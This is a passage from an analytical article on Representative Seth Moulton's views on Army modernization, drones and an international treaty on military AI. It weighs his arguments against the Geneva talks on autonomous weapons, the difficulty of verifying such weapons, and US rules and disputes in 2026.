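One relevant lesson from Ukraine is how fast a war uses up weapons. Montgomery said the fighting there had consumed eight years' production of Javelin missiles in nine months. Ukraine also adapted quickly, improvising a ground launcher for Harpoon anti-ship missiles in two months with help from Boeing, Denmark and the US Navy. Taiwan won approval to buy a similar system in 2020 but in early 2023 still did not expect delivery until 2027 or 2028. As in Ukraine, units in the Pacific would need to hide, spread out and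 stay connected, because both sides would be watching from satellites and drones.

The Army's account of its role in the Pacific supports Moulton on tanks. In May 2026, Driscoll told senators that the Army would provide logistics and long-range missiles and could disperse quickly, according to Rev. He did not mention tanks in that answer. But the case against tanks in the Pacific rests mainly on geography and would be just as strong if Russia had never invaded Ukraine. The threat in Europe is also not "old." At the June 2025 hearing, Rogers warned that withdrawing American brigades from Europe too soon could invite more Russian aggression. If the Army has to be ready for both regions, Moulton's argument justifies a smaller tank force but does not show how small it should be.

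### What the Army did in 2025 and 2026

The Army Transformation Initiative did much of what Moulton wanted, but he did not create it. DefenseScoop reported that it followed a directive from Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth. George and Driscoll designed it. Members of both parties supported its aims but complained that they knew too little about it. Representative Eric Sorensen said he was learning about the plan from his constituents, not Army leaders, according to Breaking Defense's *Army leaders need to show their ‘homework’ for transformation plans, lawmakers say* (2025).

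George wanted the Army to improve by 2026 and 2027 rather than 2030. He told the House committee that one brigade in Europe had become 300 percent more effective at "lethal targeting" in training after it tried new equipment and methods. He did not explain how the Army had measured this, and no exercise fully reproduces an enemy who jams signals, hides and adapts.

The war with Iran gave the Army a more urgent reason to change. Driscoll said that when American forces needed more defenses against Iranian Shahed drones, the Army signed contracts within five days for the Merops interceptor system and 10,000 Bumblebee drones. That is remarkably fast for the Pentagon, but a wartime purchase is weak evidence of how quickly the Army buys in peacetime.

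In May 2026 the Army began Operation Jailbreak, an effort at Fort Carson, Colorado, to make its many separate systems share data. The model was Ukraine's Delta network. Driscoll blamed the Army's isolated software on a budget process that rewarded companies for keeping their systems closed. He said the Army would "unequivocally" have tangible results in six weeks.

Lieutenant General Edmond Brown testified in the Senate Armed Services Committee's *To Receive Testimony on Army Force Modernization* (2026) that by June 16 engineers had gained access to the software connections of 78 of the 80 companies taking part. Jesse Tolleson, a senior Army procurement official, said the war with Iran had driven the project and that the Army still had to put the results to use in the field, starting in the Middle East. The Army needed the project because it had bought systems one at a time without making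 sure they would connect. Moulton's race between the services could repeat that mistake on a larger scale unless the services first agreed on common standards.

The Army's budget request for 2027 still fully funded the M1E3, a new version of the Abrams tank, and the XM30 infantry fighting vehicle. Senator Mark Kelly, the subcommittee's senior Democrat, called the spending on such vehicles "significant" and asked how the Army planned to fight when drones are everywhere.

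By then the Army was losing its top leaders. Hegseth removed George in April 2026 without explanation, along with General David Hodne, who led the new command responsible for modernizing the Army. Driscoll submitted his resignation around the end of August. He gave no public reason, but the press had widely reported his tensions with Hegseth.

General Christopher LaNeve, the acting chief of staff, also ordered a 600-soldier unit of the 173rd Airborne Brigade in Europe to stop specializing in drones and return to its main job as airborne infantry. The Army had created the unit the previous November to go wherever drones were needed, and its soldiers were building their own drones. Three senators and a House Republican demanded an explanation, according to ABC News' *Lawmakers ask Army to explain* (2026). Moulton did not sign the demand.

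The order looks like a step backward, and the lawmakers feared it would make learning from Ukraine harder. But George had wanted regular soldiers, as well as specialists, to have drones. The Army may lose little by breaking up one specialized unit if ordinary battalions receive enough drones and training. Otherwise, it will lose expertise it had only begun to build.

### His vote against the 2026 defense bill

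Moulton voted against the defense authorization act in committee on June 4, 2026, a year after he questioned George. In a statement from his office, he said the bill claimed to invest in new technology but "flatly refuses to divest from the old," which he called "fiscally indefensible and strategically stupid." His example was battleships, probably meaning the new ones President Trump has proposed, since the Navy retired its last ones decades ago.

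Old weapons were only one of his reasons for voting no. He said a yes vote would signal support for Hegseth's leadership and help pay for Trump's war with Iran, and he objected to the size of the budget. Two years earlier, under President Biden, he had told General Brown that most of the committee considered that year's budget "inadequate." His vote is therefore a poor measure of how far the bill fell short on drones and AI.

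Moulton still won several changes to the bill, including a report on the cost of the Iran war, regular assessments of how operations elsewhere affect readiness in the Pacific, and $8 million more for MIT Lincoln Laboratory, a military research center in Massachusetts. None of the provisions his office listed mentions drones or AI. One would raise funding for the T901 helicopter engine from $50 million to at least $100 million. GE Aerospace develops the engine in Lynn, in Moulton's district. The Army planned it for the Black Hawk and Apache, crewed helicopters designed in the 1970s. A better engine may well be worth the money, but it would also help keep these older helicopters flying.

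## Why does he want international rules for military AI, and could they work?

Moulton wants an international agreement on military AI because he thinks American forces will limit their AI weapons anyway, while China will limit its own less. The 2020 task force had already called for a treaty, and his argument for one is based much more on China and the speed of the technology than on Ukraine. That argument gives Washington a good reason to want an agreement but Beijing little reason to sign one. In November 2026, governments meeting in Geneva could not agree to start negotiating a binding treaty on autonomous weapons.

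### The "Geneva Convention for AI"

At a Hudson Institute event in November 2022, Moulton said that AI weapons were on course to become more dangerous than atomic ones. He wanted the United States to lead in writing treaties on their use, which he called "a national security imperative, not just a human imperative," DefenseScoop reported. In a Boston Globe op-ed on May 24, 2023, he wrote that if America fell behind in AI, "someone else will set the moral guardrails for its use," as quoted in MassLive's *Congressman Seth Moulton concerned US falling behind other countries* (2023).

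In his interview with The Cipher Brief the following week, Moulton suggested two rules. One would ban AI that kills without a human, "and therefore moral," decision. The other would ban AI programmed to ignore the conventions of war, such as the duty to limit civilian casualties. He called this his "quick take" and said experts around the world should debate it.

Moulton wants the government to concentrate on the most extreme risks of AI rather than regulate the whole industry. He told GBH that the government would never keep up with the technology, and he named warfare and disinformation among the risks it should focus on. According to Fox News Radio's *The High-Stakes Race To Militarize Artificial Intelligence*, he wanted the United States to push ahead with AI on the battlefield rather than pause, partly because he thought it could reduce civilian casualties.

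In an interview in *AI vs. Nukes* (Berg and Chatterjee, 2023), Moulton said he wanted the Pentagon to set an example by adopting its own ethical rules. But he objected to a new Pentagon office with too much control over the armed services, which he was urging to adopt AI without waiting for direction. If each service wrote its own rules, American diplomats would have trouble telling other countries what the United States was offering.

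Moulton also told Berg and Chatterjee that the Pentagon had not "done much of anything" about the dangers. This was too harsh, because the Pentagon had updated Directive 3000.09, its policy on autonomous weapons, that January. In February the State Department had also launched a declaration on responsible military use of AI, which more than 50 countries later endorsed. But the declaration is voluntary, and neither China nor Russia joined it, so it fell well short of what he wanted.

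### Why would China sign?

Moulton's strategic argument, as he gave it at the Hudson Institute, has four steps:

1. The United States will restrain its AI weapons to protect civilians, with or without a treaty.
2. China cares less about civilian casualties and will restrain its weapons less.
3. Without common rules, China's weapons will therefore probably be more lethal.
4. A binding agreement would hold both countries to the same limits, so it would make the United States safer.

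If the first three steps are right, China benefits from having no rules. In most arms control agreements, each side gives something up because the other does too. But if American forces will hold back anyway, China already has what a treaty would offer it and would only lose an advantage by signing.

Moulton says a treaty is plausible because "everybody fundamentally recognizes the risk." China could want limits for its own reasons, such as fear of accidents, terrorist attacks, or a crisis that escalates faster than its leaders can react. In November 2024, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that humans, not AI, should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. Their statement is not binding and required neither leader to give up a weapon he wanted, but it suggests that China will accept a narrow rule against something both governments fear.

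The third step is also less certain than it sounds. A weapon that doesn't distinguish between a bus and a tank may waste its warhead on the bus, and one that identifies targets badly may hit its own side. Such weapons would give China the biggest advantage in a city full of civilians, and a much smaller one in a naval war in the Pacific, the war Moulton most wants the military to prepare for.

Moulton also thinks the United States is running out of time to set standards. He told Berg and Chatterjee that it was "losing the leverage" to do so and that, as a share of defense spending, it spent half as much on AI as China did. Others have estimated a much larger gap. In July 2023, at a hearing of a subcommittee on which Moulton sat, Representative Ro Khanna put China's share at almost ten times the American one. Alexandr Wang, whose company Scale AI sells to the Pentagon, gave figures that also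 imply a ratio of about ten, according to the House Armed Services Committee's *Man and Machine* (2024). Estimates that differ by a factor of five cannot show how much leverage Washington has left. If China is pulling ahead, it also has a reason to delay negotiations.

The Council on Foreign Relations' *Stop the “Stop the Killer Robot” Debate* argues that an international ban on military AI would make it harder for law-abiding countries to defend themselves. Moulton also worries that law-abiding countries will fight at a disadvantage, but he thinks they already do and that a treaty would reduce it. The disagreement is about compliance, because a treaty would help the United States if China obeyed it but leave the country worse off if China signed and ignored it.

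### Who could check the software?

Moulton described to GBH a hypothetical robot that would kill Ukrainian soldiers and spare civilians, but would "kill everything in its path" if someone turned off a switch. He said Vladimir Putin would turn off the switch immediately if he received such a robot. A treaty would be hard to enforce against this kind of weapon, because an inspector who examined it before the war would have found it lawful.

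Inspectors can count missiles and measure nuclear material, but they may struggle to tell whether a drone picks its own targets. It can have the same camera, processor and body as one that follows a target chosen by its pilot. The difference may be a software update, which a soldier could install after the inspectors leave. Even taking a captured drone apart, as Ukrainian intelligence did with Russia's V2U, doesn't show how often it chose its own targets.

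Moulton concedes that countries would cheat, but he told Fox News that the Geneva Conventions had "helped a lot" even though countries had broken them too. That is a fair reply to anyone who demands perfect compliance, but the conventions mostly govern things that leave evidence, such as the treatment of prisoners and attacks on hospitals. A truck destroyed by an autonomous drone looks the same as one destroyed by a pilot, so a country could repeatedly break a rule against machine decisions without anyone being able to prove it.

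His rule against AI that disregards the laws of war would be easier to enforce, because investigators could look at who died. It would also add less, because international law already forbids deliberate attacks on civilians, whatever weapon an army uses. The main modern treaty, the First Additional Protocol to the Geneva Conventions, also requires its parties to review new weapons for legality. The United States accepts many of the treaty's rules but, unlike China and Russia, has not joined it, which American negotiators would have to explain if they called for a new Geneva Convention.

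A treaty could instead limit things that outsiders can see or test. It could restrict how long an autonomous weapon may search or how large an area it may cover, or allow it to attack vehicles but not people. It could also require governments to keep records of each attack and hand them over after a suspected violation. These measures would not stop a government determined to cheat, but they would give investigators something to check. Moulton has not said which of them he would support.

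### Nuclear weapons and blinding lasers

Moulton's main precedent is nuclear arms control. He told The Cipher Brief that the world had united to limit nuclear weapons shortly after the United States developed them, and that the agreements had "largely stood the test of time" and prevented the use of nuclear weapons ever since.

International control of nuclear weapons came slowly. An American plan for international control of atomic energy failed in 1946. The Non-Proliferation Treaty did not open for signature until 1968, when five countries already had the bomb, and India, Pakistan and North Korea have since built their own. Fear of retaliation probably did at least as much as any treaty to prevent nuclear war. New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian long-range nuclear weapons, expired in February 2026.

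Moulton is right that bitter rivals signed arms agreements during the Cold War. But AI, unlike nuclear weapons, does not require rare materials or large, conspicuous factories. Wang told the July 2023 hearing that AI might matter as much as nuclear weapons but would be "ubiquitous," because militaries could use it in every activity. Klon Kitchen of the American Enterprise Institute, a conservative think tank, pointed out that private companies were developing most of it for commercial use and publishing much of it openly. He called the result "instant proliferation." Both men thought militaries would still need their own data to build good weapons, so the spread of AI models would not put every country on equal terms.

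The ban on blinding lasers, Moulton's other example, is a closer parallel to military AI. Governments adopted it in 1995, before armies had used such lasers widely, as a protocol to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons. The Geneva talks on autonomous weapons take place under the same convention. Moulton said that blinding lasers are fairly easy to make and that armies do not use them, which is broadly true.

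The ban is also narrow. It covers only lasers specifically designed to blind people permanently, so armies gave up a cruel weapon of limited value and kept the lasers they use to measure distances and guide bombs. Autonomous drones may be extremely valuable, and better jamming makes them more so. The laser ban is therefore a good model for prohibiting one especially objectionable type, such as autonomous weapons that hunt people, but a poor one for Moulton's rule, which would cover every AI weapon that kills without a human decision.

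Landmines are a less encouraging precedent. Most countries joined the 1997 treaty banning antipersonnel mines, but the United States, Russia and China did not. Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Finland and Poland followed the ban in peacetime, but they left the treaty after Russia invaded Ukraine because they wanted the option of using mines against a Russian attack. If these democracies conclude from Ukraine's experience that they also need autonomous drones, they may be as reluctant as Russia to give them up.

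### Does the human decision survive jamming?

Moulton's rule against AI that kills without a human decision works for the most common kind of AI drone in Ukraine, because the pilot still chooses the target.

Moulton's rule puts an army at a disadvantage when its drones lose their link before anyone has chosen a target. Suppose an army sends out 100 drones and jamming cuts off 40 of them before that point. If the army follows the rule, it loses the use of those 40. An enemy in the same position that ignores the rule can let its 40 drones look for something to attack. Some will hit the wrong target, but a commander who is losing ground may accept that. The disadvantage grows as jammers improve, so the temptation to break the rule would be greatest in the kind of war Moulton wants the military to learn from.

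One possible solution is for a commander to make the decision earlier, for example by approving attacks on armored vehicles within a certain area for the next 20 minutes after checking that no civilians are there. A person would then have made a moral decision, though not about any particular vehicle. Moulton has not said whether that would be enough. If it is, his rule permits many autonomous weapons; otherwise, it is much stricter than American policy. The Congressional Research Service's *Pentagon-Anthropic Dispute over Autonomous Weapon Systems* explains that Directive 3000.09 sets out an approval process for autonomous weapons but does not ban them.

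Missile defense raises a similar problem. Moulton told GBH that the Patriot system finds targets itself but needs a person to push the button. Patriot also has an automatic mode, which crews can use when missiles arrive too fast for them to approve each shot. Shooting down a missile usually kills no one, so his rule might allow it. But during the 2003 invasion of Iraq, in which Moulton served, Patriot batteries also shot down a British Tornado and a US Navy fighter, killing three airmen.

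Even when a person must approve each attack, the decision can become a formality. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Hands on the Trigger* (2026) argues that people tend to trust the machine, have too little time and cannot keep up with its speed, so they end up "rubber-stamping" its choices. The group campaigns for AI regulation, and how often this happens will depend on the weapon and the crew. But the argument points to a gap in Moulton's proposal, which requires a human decision without saying how much time or information the human must have.

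The rule does not contradict his call for AI in every new weapon, since AI can navigate, spot obstacles or follow a chosen target without deciding whom to kill. But putting AI in every new weapon would make the rule harder to enforce. If they all carried cameras and software that recognized targets, many would need only an update to become autonomous, and treaty inspectors would have to check nearly everything the military owned.

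Moulton did not mention jamming when he explained his proposal in 2022 and 2023. He did say the United States could already build autonomous drones "if we really wanted to," so he knew the technology was close. He has not publicly explained what an army should do when following his rule means losing a battle.

### The Geneva talks

Members of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons have discussed autonomous weapons for more than a decade. They held a review conference in Geneva from November 16 to 20, 2026, to consider a possible basis for an agreement, as described beforehand in *Regulating ‘Killer Robots’* (Travers, 2026). Midway through the conference, the campaign group Stop Killer Robots counted 98 countries in favor of binding rules, about half the countries in the world (*98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*). In *Autonomous weapons* (2026),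 the International Committee of the Red Cross urged governments to act immediately to preserve "meaningful human control" over the use of force.

The conference did not agree to open negotiations on a new protocol. An expert group will continue drafting rules until 2028 and will recommend whether they should be binding, according to 日本時事新聞's *自律型兵器、法的拘束力ある規制の交渉入りに合意できず* (2026). Decisions under the convention require consensus, so one government can block a proposal that 98 others support. The United States has long preferred voluntary commitments to a binding treaty.

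Dakota Digital Academy's *In Defense of (Virtuous) Autonomous Systems*, an essay written before the conference, argues that the major powers were obviously never going to accept a ban and that years of talks in Geneva were a waste. The result in November fits that view. Supporters of a treaty could leave the convention and negotiate among themselves, as governments did for landmines and cluster munitions, or go through the UN General Assembly. Either route would probably produce a treaty faster. But Moulton's strategic argument depends on China accepting the same limits as the United States, which a treaty without China would not achieve.

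### American rules in 2026

Moulton told Fox News in 2023 that he trusted the Pentagon not to let AI make military decisions on its own. That trust is harder to justify now. Human Rights Watch's *US Military's Dangerous Slide Toward Fully Autonomous Killing* (2026) reported in March that a January Pentagon memo on AI had apparently dropped a requirement that operators be able to exercise appropriate judgment over autonomous weapons. In June, a presidential memorandum dealt with revising Directive 3000.09 itself. If American restraint is weakening, so is the first step of Moulton's argument. But weaker restraint could help diplomacy, because the United States would have something to trade in negotiations.

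The Pentagon also fought with the AI company Anthropic, which refused to allow the use of its models for fully autonomous weapons or domestic surveillance. The Defense Department labeled the company a "supply chain risk," and the White House ordered federal agencies to stop using its products. A judge temporarily blocked both measures in late March, and the government said it would appeal, according to Defense One (2026). In 2022 Moulton wanted private companies to help write the ethical rules for military AI, but the government punished Anthropic for trying to set one.

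Anthropic's position only partly matches Moulton's. Anthropic called the partially autonomous weapons in Ukraine "vital to the defense of democracy" and said that even fully autonomous weapons might prove critical to national defense. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, objected that today's most advanced AI was not reliable enough for fully autonomous weapons. Better technology could resolve that objection but not Moulton's, because he thinks a decision to kill is moral only if a human makes it.

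The Senate Armed Services Committee approved rules for autonomous weapons on June 10 as part of its defense authorization bill. The rules emphasize human judgment and "ultimate human responsibility," but they also urge the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of the technology (Liang, 2026, *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*). Senator Mark Kelly added a provision meant to keep humans in authority over lethal force (O'Shaughnessy and Oyer, 2026, *Sen. Kelly amendment in defense bill would ensure ‘ultimate human responsibility’*). Responsibility is a weaker standard than Moulton's, because an officer can be responsible for an attack even if a machine chose the target. The rules were not yet law in October, when the Center for American Progress' *Congress Should Put Commonsense Guardrails on Military Use of AI* urged Congress to include strong safeguards in the final bill.

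A House bill introduced in July comes closer to his position. The Human Authority over Autonomous Weapons Act, from Representatives Beyer, Barrett and Jacobs, would require meaningful human control. For five years, the military would also have to check any AI-identified target against a source that does not use AI, according to the *Washington Examiner*'s *Should a robot decide who dies on the battlefield?*, an opinion piece in favor of the bill. That check could prevent terrible mistakes, but a drone that has lost its communications link often could not perform it. The bill will lapse unless Congress passes it before January 3, 2027.

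Both measures would bind only the United States. By Moulton's own reasoning, they could put American forces at a greater disadvantage unless other countries accepted similar limits. He might still support them as the example he wanted the Pentagon to set.

Moulton does not appear to have commented publicly on the Senate rules, the House bill or the Anthropic dispute, and it is unclear whether he has backed either measure.

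In 2023 Moulton worried that people might not take the dangers seriously until there was "a terrible disaster." In February 2026, an American attack during the war with Iran hit a girls' school in Minab and killed at least 168 people, according to *Challenging the Pentagon's Push for Weaponized AI* (2026), a case against military AI by the Friends Committee on National Legislation, a Quaker lobbying group. It remains unclear whether AI helped select the target, and more than 160 members of Congress have demanded to know what caused the attack.
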